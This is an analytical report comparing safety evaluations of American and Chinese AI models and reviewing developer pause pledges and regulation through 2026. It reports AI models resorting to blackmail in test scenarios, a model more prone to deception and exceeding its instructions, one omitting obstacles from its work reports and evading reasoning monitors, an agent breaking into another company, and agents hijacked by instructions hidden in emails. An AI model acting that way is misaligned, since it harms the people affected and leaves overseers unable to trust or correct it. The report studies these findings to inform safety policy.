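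GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. The test didn't check whether the answers were correct, so a confident but useless answer counted against a model as much as a dangerous one.

Other testers found much the same on cyberattacks. SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it. The safeguards on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro also barely hindered AISI's tests. Three testers have therefore found that GLM-5.2 will do offensive cyber work. Refusing such work isn't always right, because people who defend networks need some of the same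 help.

UK AISI and CAISI found in July 2026 that Moonshot's Kimi K3 didn't refuse such work either. The two institutes had the American models' hosted safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability, so the finding doesn't compare safeguards. CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May, covered only capability and cost.

The American models' safeguards aren't secure either. AISI found a way past the protections of every system it tested, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. The protections varied widely in strength, and its testers were taking longer to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different harmful requests.

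### Hijacked agents and blackmail

An attacker can hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. In the 2025 evaluation, agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on American frontier models. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords, all in a simulation.

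GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, did far better in 2026. CAISI tried 31 public attacks, hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none of them hijacked it. When CAISI used a program to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. The second result is weaker evidence because the test used only one malicious task and one place to hide the instructions.

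Another type of test checks whether a model will misbehave without an attacker. In one scenario in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, Agarwal (2026) gave models an opportunity to blackmail someone and ran each set-up 100 times. DeepSeek V4 Pro behaved harmfully in 98% of runs, OpenAI's older GPT-4o in 13% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Kimi K3 did so in 4% of runs through Moonshot's own service, and in 22% to 26% when another company hosted the weights. The two Chinese models therefore differed by at least 72 percentage points, compared with 13 for the two American ones. These results come from one auditor, and nobody else seems to have reproduced them, although the logs are public.

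### Comparing many developers

Concordia AI runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which covers models from 15 developers, including American and Chinese ones. It looks at cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each area, a model gets a capability score and a safety score, the latter based on measures such as how often it refuses harmful requests and how honest it is. The platform combines the two scores into a risk index that rises with capability and falls with safety.

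A weak model can get a low index without good safeguards, so the safety scores are a better measure of precautions in a country whose models lag behind.

The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, gave OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models consistently low risk indices in all four areas. Because these models were among the most capable in the world, their low indices must reflect good safety scores. They were also the only two families that always scored above 80 out of 100 in a test with 31 jailbreak methods. The risk indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax peaked early, then fell in every area except loss of control. Tencent's Hunyuan became much riskier in biology, and xAI's Grok in loss of control. Over the year, the highest index on the platform rose by 17% for chemical risks, 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology and 50% for loss of control.

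In its first-quarter report, published in May 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety had stagnated. It launched a second version of the platform in July, and in August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that rise may come from changes to the platform rather than the models, so results from the two versions can't safely be read as a single trend.

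As a Chinese organisation, Concordia AI has no national reason to rank two American developers first, so that result is more credible from it than from CAISI. It's less clear how independent Concordia AI is of the Chinese developers it tests. Five of its staff and three people from Z.ai wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) together. A tester that wants developers to adopt its framework has some reason to stay on good terms with them.

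In January 2026, a team led by Fudan University in Shanghai published another comparison, *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro...* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The team tested three American models and one Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. The table shows the percentage of safe responses. "Regulation" means compliance with rules such as the EU AI Act.

| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-VL | Grok 4.1 Fast |
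|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, standard tests | 92 | 88 | 80 | 67 |
| Text, jailbreaks | 54 | 41 | 33 | 46 |
| Text, 18 languages | 78 | 67 | 64 | 46 |
| Text, regulation | 90 | 74 | 77 | 46 |
| Text with images, standard tests | 92 | 83 | 83 | 68 |
| Text with images, jailbreaks | 97 | 75 | 79 | 68 |

GPT-5.2 comes first in every row, but the difference between countries is small. On the standard text tests, the three American models average 82% and Qwen3-VL gets 80%, while GPT-5.2 and Grok, both American, are 25 points apart on those tests. Qwen3-VL is about level with the American average across languages and seven points ahead on regulation. It is well behind only on text jailbreaks, by 14 points. Ma and colleagues describe Grok as last or nearly last throughout, but it came second on text jailbreaks in their results.

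The method could have raised or lowered the Chinese model's score. For three of the five standard text tests, Ma and colleagues used another Qwen model to remove easy prompts. That probably left prompts that are hard for Qwen models, which would lower Qwen3-VL's score. An Alibaba program then judged the answers to four of the five tests, and it might give higher ratings to answers written in the style of its own model family. The size of both effects is unknown, so a two-point difference means very little.

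Other tests also find big differences among Chinese models. *Who Judges the Judges?*, a Chinese-language safety test from September 2026, compared four of them and found that Qwen3.5 and MiniMax-M2.5 gave far fewer unsafe answers than DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5. Differences in how often the models refused did not fully explain this ranking. In July 2026, the security company F5 scored Qwen3.5 at 81 and GLM-5.2 at 47 for resistance to jailbreaks and similar attacks. The leader, Claude Sonnet 5, scored 93.

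F5's low score for GLM-5.2 seems inconsistent with CAISI's finding that the model resisted public jailbreaks fairly well. The two testers used different attacks, and CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, which may be easier to jailbreak than Qwen3.5. F5 benefits commercially when customers worry about insecure models, but that wouldn't explain why it scored one Chinese model so much lower than another.

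### Why a gap appears

A gap in refusal rates between American and Chinese models has at least four possible causes, and the rates alone don't show which are responsible. Testing each cause requires a comparison that holds the other three fixed.

| Possible cause | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Weaker safety training | American and Chinese open-weight models of similar capability, both without added filters |
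| No filter around an open model | One model with and without its provider's filter, with all other settings the same |
| Language and choice of prompts | The same requests in several languages, on subjects chosen by testers from both countries |
| A lag in capability | A Chinese model and an older American model of equal capability |

#### Filters

Suppose two developers, Larch and Alder, train their models equally well, and each model on its own complies with 20% of harmful requests. Larch offers its model only as a hosted service, with a filter that blocks nine in ten of the harmful answers. Alder publishes its model's weights. A tester who uses Larch's service and downloads Alder's model will find that Larch's complies with 2% of harmful requests and Alder's with 20%, even though both were trained equally well.

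This is close to what CAISI did in 2026. It tested the American models through online services, with the filters that ordinary customers get, and ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 on its own servers without filters. It warns that Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own service might give different results. The comparison is a fair measure of what a criminal can get, since a criminal can download the weights too, but not of how carefully the developers trained their models.

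A filter that caught a little over nine in ten harmful answers could in theory account for the whole 2025 gap between 94% and 8%. The best evidence against this is gpt-oss, an American model with public weights. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives a range of 5% to 12% for the American models. If that range includes gpt-oss running without a filter, an open-weight model can resist common jailbreaks, and DeepSeek's poor result came mostly from its training. TechRepublic also reports that CAISI ran the models' weights itself, but this can hardly be true of GPT-5 and Opus 4, whose weights aren't public.

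Agarwal tested Kimi K3 with and without Moonshot's filter, using harmful and harmless prompts that look alike. With the filter, the model refused 98% of the harmful prompts and 70% of the harmless ones. Without the filter, it refused 86.5% of the harmful prompts and 4% of the harmless ones. The filter therefore blocked a few more harmful requests but also most of the legitimate ones. A tester who used only Moonshot's service would have wrongly concluded that the model itself was overcautious.

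Other results changed even more. Kimi K3 tried to persuade someone to support undermining human control in 95% of runs, up from 7%, and its score on an honesty test fell from 0.94 to 0.51. But Agarwal had also switched off the model's reasoning, the step in which it works through a problem before answering. Either change could have caused these differences. To separate their effects, someone would have to test all four combinations of filter and reasoning, each on or off.

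#### Languages and prompts

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) looks mainly at political requests. It measures the share of initially refused requests that a jailbreak could unlock. In English, jailbreaks unlocked 75% for the Chinese models and 41% for the American ones, a gap of 34 points. The gap was 14 points in Chinese (66% against 52%) and 12 points in French (60% against 48%). In English, jailbreaks unlocked 68% for Qwen3.8 Max and 16% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, but in Chinese both were at 38% or 39%.

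The jailbreak tests used only requests that each model had already refused, so the requests varied between models. The results for political requests also may not apply to requests about weapons. Even so, a national comparison that uses only English probably makes American models look better than they would to users elsewhere.

The subject can matter as much as the language. DeepSeek refused 90% of the political requests about China and 11% of those about other countries. A tester could therefore make it look very strict or very lax by choosing which country to ask about.

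The type of test can reverse the ranking of Chinese and American models, so accurate quotations from one study could support a claim that either country's models are safer. In *ELBench* (2026), an education test, Chinese models refused 95% to almost 100% of the requests they should refuse, while American models refused only 40% to 50%. Some of those requests concerned subjects that are sensitive only in a particular region, while others would be harmful anywhere. On adversarial requests, GPT-5.4 scored 100% and Claude 90%, while several Chinese models scored between 40% and 70%.

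#### Capability

A less capable model may be worse at recognising a disguised request, and its developer may have had less time to learn about attacks. The study of political requests offers some support for this. Jailbreaks in English unlocked 81% of the requests that GPT-4o, an American model released in 2024, had refused, which is more than the average for Chinese models. Newer American models did better, and their developers may have learned defences that Chinese developers will adopt later.

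But capability can't explain all of the difference. In English, jailbreaks overcame 64% of GPT-5.5's refusals and 8% of Claude Opus 4.7's, although both are 2026 models near the frontier. The American models in CAISI's safeguard tests also included Opus 4.6, which is four months older than GLM-5.2 and about equally good at cyberattacks. GLM-5.2 still answered biological questions much more often than the American models. Comparing it with Opus 4.6 removes most of the lag in capability, but of the two, only Opus 4.6 had a filter.

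#### Training

The remaining evidence suggests real differences in safety training, but more between developers than between countries. DeepSeek's models did badly in tests by CAISI and Agarwal, and in the Chinese-language *Who Judges the Judges?*, so American bias and the use of English are unlikely to explain all of its results. The exception is Agarwal's test on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, which gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a harm score of 0.03, GPT-4o and Kimi K3 0.05, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 0.20, where lower is better. Judged on this benchmark alone, DeepSeek would rank as the safest of the four, but one benchmark can't overturn the other results.

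A convincing comparison between countries would start with gpt-oss and several Chinese open-weight models of similar capability. The tester would run all of them on its own servers, in English and Chinese, with requests about weapons and cyberattacks that testers from both countries had agreed on. It would then repeat the test through each developer's service. The first round would mostly measure the effects of training, and the second would show how much the developers' filters add. No comparison so far has done all of this, although it would cost far less than training a model.

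### What the tests don't measure

Even a perfect test of a model's behaviour would cover only some of its developer's precautions. It wouldn't show whether a spy could steal the weights, what the developer's engineers let the model do before launch, or whether anyone would stop a release after a bad result. For example, Z.ai's decision to delay publishing GLM-5.3's weights didn't change how often the model refuses requests. A developer could also score badly because its model is willing to help with security work, even if it offers that model only to customers it has checked.

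CAISI also did not test open-weight models after the further training that can remove their refusals, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models. This limitation applies to gpt-oss as much as to GLM-5.2. Good safety training in an open-weight model protects against casual misuse and accidents, but much less against a skilled attacker.

Official tests can also miss models whose developers choose not to take part. CAICT, the Chinese government think tank, invited companies to register their models for safety tests in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publicise results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A company that expects a poor result can decide not to register. CAISI and AISI can download open-weight models and test them without asking, but developers of closed models can decline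 to take part, and American developers release most closed models.

Models can also detect that they're being tested. In Agarwal's audit, the unfiltered Kimi K3 wrote that the scenario was a test in 91% of the blackmail runs and in 98% of the runs in which it could have caused a death. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 61% of runs, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 Pro almost never did. Kimi K3 never caused the death but sometimes resorted to blackmail, so detecting a test doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Detection also makes the low rates for Kimi K3 and Claude harder to trust than the high rate for DeepSeek, because a model that behaves well in an obvious test may behave differently in real use.

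## How developers and governments have behaved under competition

Race models predict that developers will drop precautions if they expect their rivals to do the same. What developers have written since 2025 mostly fits that prediction. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two highest-scoring companies in the AI Safety Index, both have safety frameworks that can require less of them when a rival is careless. But both companies held back work on new models in 2026, which fits the prediction less well, because doing so disadvantaged them somewhat and no frontier AI law required it.

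### Pause pledges that depend on rivals

In 2025, Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy matched each level of capability with safeguards. Anthropic had to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

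Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry-wide measures alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Some race models support this argument, while in others a single careful developer still lowers the risk. Anthropic also writes that this situation hasn't arisen yet, so it dropped the pledge in anticipation.

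For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its existing protections. Its own plans differ most from its recommendations for developers when a model could automate the work of large research teams. Anthropic thinks the developer of such a model should be able to show that even attackers backed by leading states couldn't use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security research, log all critical development work and publish its findings.

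An appendix describes two situations in which Anthropic would still delay a "highly capable" model:

- Anthropic is clearly ahead, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It would delay until it could strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It would delay until its own precautions were at least as good as theirs.

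Neither situation covers a close race against a careless rival, when precautions are under the most pressure. The second situation is also hard to establish, because a single secretive competitor can rule it out. DeepSeek, for example, publishes no dangerous-capability tests. The threshold for "highly capable" is also high. In February, Anthropic linked it to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

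Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and pushed for the change, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that earlier versions of the policy already let the company revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, but he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that its commitments were binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders believe the company broke its word, and asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

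Karnofsky is right that the old pledge let Anthropic avoid stopping if it openly rewrote its policy. But stopping was the default, and now Anthropic can continue unless it decides that one of two narrow situations applies. In July, it later added to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, which indicates its intentions but doesn't oblige it to do anything.

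The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause.

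There is some logic to a clause that lets a company weaken its safeguards when a rival's are weaker. If anyone can download a model that gives expert help with a pathogen, a refusal from OpenAI's model stops fewer people than it used to. The requirement to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's also prevents two companies from using each other as an excuse to remove them all. But one careless developer could lead every company with such a clause to lower its safeguards to just above that developer's.

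Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When its internal safety advisers judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they consider the risk from other companies' models with the same capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't seem to require the company to announce this publicly. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) bases its conclusion on an analysis of which actions the framework demands, encourages or merely allows.

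The evidence on Google DeepMind and Meta is less direct. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the AI Safety Index's reviewers found that Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause near danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". A race would lead competitors to weaken their commitments in this way, but the finding doesn't show that Google DeepMind or Meta did so because of rivals.

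State laws that hold developers to their own frameworks may not cover these pledges, because the pledges may appear only in voluntary documents and not in those written to comply with the law. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets Californian and European requirements. Its Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its internal practices, some of which go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also addresses California's law in separate compliance documents.

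### Shorter tests and looser standards

The effect of competition on testing is harder to document because outsiders rarely see the schedule. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports from spring 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report on the model about three weeks later. Similarly, OpenAI used GPT-5.5 widely within the company before outside testers had finished.

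A shorter review isn't necessarily worse. Under its framework, OpenAI runs automated tests on most models and brings in experts when the results call for it, which should save time. A late report is harder to excuse, because customers are using the model before anyone outside the company can read about its risks.

Developers have also changed what their safeguards have to withstand. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that its main concern was many people getting access to the models without safeguards, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by an employee. This may well be correct, but the change also made the standard easier to meet.

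The most consequential omission was at OpenAI in 2026. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said this was because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. He was admitting bad judgement, but there is no direct evidence that pressure from rivals caused it.

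### The pauses of 2026

The same company then slowed down. The table lists the main cases in which American developers held something back in the second half of 2026.

| | What it held back | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare models for release, and its largest planned run | About two weeks for the first | The Hugging Face breach and the cyber capabilities of its Astra model |
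| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Unclear | Work on safety and security |
| OpenAI, September | GPT-6.1 Astra | Dropped; a successor came out in November | Poor results on alignment tests |
| Anthropic, by November | Pre-training of new frontier models | Six weeks | Strengthening safety |
| Meta, by September | A Muse model | Unclear | Safety and security concerns |

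OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the August pause to the breach and to early evidence that Astra might reach the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached this level, at which a model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance at each step. The framework requires safeguards for such a model during development as well as at release. OpenAI did act on its threshold, although the framework's wording may guarantee little.

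Constantin reports that the new monitoring samples every token a model processes, aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, and adds about 20% to the computing needed. A training run that used to take ten weeks would take about twelve on the same chips. OpenAI made the monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as its Sol model.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. He credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but argues that a private company shouldn't make that decision. It depended on OpenAI's own tests and its view of how bad a result had to be to justify scrapping the model. A company with the same results and less money might have released it.

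OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks after the planned October release of its predecessor. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which reviews OpenAI's safety report, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading some monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI therefore avoided releasing a clearly worse-behaved model but did not require the next one to be clearly better.

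Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, mentioned his company's delay in September while suggesting that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. The only evidence for the delay is Meta's own account.

A developer that withholds a model loses sales, but its staff can still use the model to write code and build the next one. The race to build the best model could therefore continue at full speed even if nobody released anything. In November, employees described unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic that were stronger than anything on the market in mathematics, science and AI research but harder to control, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). The companies were debating whether to keep future models in-house or stop training more advanced ones. Keeping models in-house protects the public from misuse but leaves the risks of internal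 use, as Anthropic acknowledged.

### Why developers stopped

American companies' lead of months over Chinese ones doesn't explain much about how they behave, because OpenAI and Anthropic are each other's fiercest rivals and a two-week pause could matter between them. OpenAI says that pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models hurt its competitive position, and that it made such choices without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI was arguing for shared standards when it said this, so it had a reason to stress the sacrifice.

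Fear of liability is a more plausible explanation for OpenAI's pause in August. No frontier law ordered a pause, but laws on hacking and negligence apply to AI companies too, and OpenAI's agents had just broken into another business. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June was also a recent warning. The European Commission's questions about escaped agents can't explain the pause because they came only in November.

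Reputation probably mattered too. Both companies sell to businesses and need investors, and a second break-in would have been worse than the first. Customers also have reason to avoid a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, because an agent that deceives its user and ignores instructions is a bad product even if it never causes a catastrophe.

The simplest explanation for OpenAI's pauses is that it had lost control of its own systems and wanted to regain it. OpenAI gave two reasons in August, a past breach and a model that could make a future breach worse. Anthropic's delay is harder to explain this way because, according to InfoCom, the company said it made the decision independently of any safety incidents.

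In each of these explanations, the developer would bear much of the harm from its own carelessness, and race models predict caution in that situation even without a law. The pauses are therefore weak evidence that developers would also pause for risks that fall mostly on other people. None of the stated reasons in the table mentions biological weapons. The two pauses of known length lasted two and six weeks, so they show only that developers will accept short delays.

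### Governments in the same race

Governments can also drop precautions to keep up. The European Union appears to have done so in 2026, when it postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. The change, as the National Law Review describes it, concerns a different part of the act from the one that covers frontier models, so it helped European businesses that use AI but did little for frontier developers. The duties for general-purpose models stayed in place, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them within a week of the postponement taking effect.

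The race account fits the United States better. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* recalls that the Trump administration appeared to oppose restrictions on frontier developers in 2025 because it wanted American companies free to compete with China. Some officials changed their minds after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and said it was too destabilising to release publicly, which led to the voluntary June order. Concern about competition therefore prevented binding rules, but evidence of a specific danger still changed policy even though competition had not eased.

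Another contributor suggests instead that both countries are regulating AI much as they regulated the internet. China wrote many rules to control information and the market, while the United States left most oversight to companies, lawsuits and existing agencies. On this view, Washington would have been slow to pass binding rules even without a Chinese competitor. Officials who cite China may be giving the most persuasive reason for a policy they would have preferred anyway.

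Beijing has added AI rules since 2025 rather than relaxing them, and its draft export controls of October 2026 would add more. The draft's lenient treatment of open weights is a concession to industry, but the industry previously faced no such controls. Chinese courts and arbitrators have also ruled against companies that dismissed workers to replace them with AI. The binding rules require so little on catastrophic risk that Beijing has almost nothing to relax in that area.

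ChinaFile's contributors describe a mixed reaction in China to Anthropic's Mythos model. It raised concern about the country's cyber defences and made building comparable offensive tools seem more urgent. Anthropic had withheld the model as a precaution, and Chinese officials had asked for access without success. When a precaution leaves only one country with a weapon, other countries can see it as a threat, though Mythos would have alarmed Beijing at least as much if Anthropic had released it.

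### How large a lead a slowdown needs

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the argument about China explicit in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He favours slowing development, but thinks that if democracies slow by more than their lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which wouldn't be slowing, will pull ahead. He therefore thinks democracies should make their lead as large as possible. The usual means are export controls on chips and measures to stop Chinese developers from training on the outputs of American models.

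With an American lead of four to seven months, a six-week delay across the whole American industry would use up between a fifth and a third of that lead if Chinese developers kept their pace. Several such delays would eliminate it. A pause at one company would reduce the country's lead less, because its American rivals would keep going.

Chinese developers might not keep up their pace if American companies slowed down. One ChinaFile contributor argues that they depend on Silicon Valley for ideas about what to build and, to some degree, for models to learn from. If so, they would slow down somewhat when American companies released less, and the United States could slow down for longer than its current lead would otherwise allow. That would no longer hold if Chinese developers found their own way forward, and they would have more reason to do so the longer the slowdown lasted.

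Qian objects that no lead will ever feel large enough. When people in Washington told her that they would be comfortable slowing down with a bigger lead, she asked how big, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks American anxiety depends less on measured capability than on impressions of China's other strengths, which can give Americans a new reason to worry whenever the measured gap looks comfortable.

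Her evidence on those impressions is fairly good. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff. Chinese makes up only around 1.1% of web content, so Chinese developers train on much the same text as American ones. She concludes that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of development.

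Qian's objection counts more against how people use Amodei's argument than against the argument itself. It can be true that a country shouldn't slow down by more than its lead even if its politicians will never admit to having one. A government could answer her by committing in advance to slow down once its lead reaches a specific figure, and by stating how it will measure that lead. Anthropic has left the same gap in its own policy, where it promises to delay if it has a "significant lead" but doesn't say how many months that is.

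Widening the lead also has drawbacks. Some race models predict that a rival that falls far enough behind may take more risks to catch up, and export controls give it little reason to cooperate. ByteDance has set up a team to study alignment and dangerous capabilities, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3. Both examples suggest that some Chinese developers may be willing to slow down.

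### Rules that also hurt cheaper rivals

The measures that would widen the lead would also protect American companies from cheaper competitors. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI reportedly supports a push in Congress to tighten chip controls, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned policymakers about Chinese open-weight models. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, finds the timing of the calls for a slowdown "very suspicious" because they came as those models were undercutting American prices. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, fears the large companies could form a "safety cartel".

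Loke thinks the companies' real safety concerns are mixed with commercial anxiety, and von Thun believes many of their views are sincere. Open weights also pose a risk whatever the companies' motives, since people already distribute versions of open models with the refusals removed. Mistral, which publishes its weights, replies that customers can add the controls they need and that outsiders can examine an open model. This helps honest customers, but criminals won't add the controls.

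It is better to judge a proposal by whom it would bind than by its supporters' motives. Chip controls and limits on training from another model's outputs restrict rivals and place almost no burden on the leading American developers, so they deserve the most suspicion. The three state laws, by contrast, impose their heaviest duties only on large developers. A pause in a developer's own training is the hardest to explain as an attack on competitors.

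OpenAI's latest proposal falls somewhere in between. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want shared standards that limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities and require companies to prove their safeguards are adequate before crossing each limit. According to InfoCom, OpenAI argues that this would let companies keep developing stronger models without putting more careful companies at a disadvantage. The limits would bind the leading companies first, which counts in the proposal's favour, but it leaves open who would enforce them and what role governments would have.

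It also needs a measure that everyone trusts. OpenAI suggests starting with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text, combined with other tests. Pachocki concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures come from its own internal code, so a rival can't check them. A company could appear to stay below a limit by choosing which text to use for the measurement.

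## Whether rules have changed what developers do

Developers publish more safety documents now that California and the European Union require some of them, and the timing and wording of several show that the laws prompted them. There is much less evidence that the laws made anyone test harder or release models more cautiously. The clearest case of a rule changing products comes from China, but that rule doesn't concern catastrophic risk.

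### How to measure the effect of a law

Ideally, a researcher would compare how much developers' practice changed after a law with how much it changed over the same period at developers the law doesn't cover. Suppose developers under a new law go from running 10 recommended tests to 16, while developers elsewhere go from 4 to 8. The law probably accounts for about two of the six added tests, because developers elsewhere added four without it. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have added the same number of tests.

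Comparing regulated developers with unregulated ones is difficult in frontier AI. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers only five to eight companies. Most of them also sell in Europe, so European and Californian rules affect the same developers at nearly the same time. Chinese developers are the obvious comparison group, but they also differ in capability, release strategy and domestic law. In 2026, the new cyber capabilities and the summer's break-ins also gave every developer reasons for caution unrelated to regulation.

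The remaining evidence is circumstantial. A law is more likely to have caused a change in a developer's practices if the change came just before a deadline, copied the law's wording or affected only the products the law covers.

### The Seoul promises as a baseline

In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, 16 companies, later joined by four more, voluntarily agreed to publish their risk thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields.

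By September 2024 only four companies had published a safety framework, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). The signatories had promised to publish theirs by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) dates Meta's framework to 3 February and those of G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Cohere to the next eight days. Nvidia's is dated 17 February, slightly late. Seven of the twelve signatories that have published a framework did so within these 15 days. The deadline is the most plausible explanation, so a public promise with a date can get companies to publish even without a penalty.

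xAI met the deadline only with a draft, which it finalised in August. Eight signatories still had no full framework in December 2025, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They were 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) from China, Mistral, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, IBM and Samsung. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Nine of the 11 American signatories had published a framework, compared with three of the six from other countries outside China and none of the three Chinese ones. This American lead existed before any law required a framework, so SB 53 can't explain it.

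Many of the published frameworks promised little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve on 65 criteria and gave low marks. It found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which helped write G42's framework, as SaferAI's founder said in a talk, *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025). That gave them a reason to be generous to at least one company.

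Companies' record on earlier voluntary promises was also uneven. A study cited in a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that they did best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing model weights. This may be partly because outsiders can check a watermark much more easily than a company's internal security.

### What appeared when the laws took effect

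The timing and wording of two company frameworks are strong evidence that the companies wrote them because of SB 53. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect. In it, Anthropic promises to justify material changes within 30 days, and Zhu notes that the wording follows the statute almost exactly. On 30 December, xAI replaced its Risk Management Framework with a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, which is almost the law's term.

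The same thing happened with AB 2013, a Californian law on disclosing training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted documents to comply with it. Anthropic's was the most detailed, while Google posted a brief statement covering everything from Search to Gemini. A disclosure law can evidently get companies to publish something, but what they publish varies greatly from company to company.

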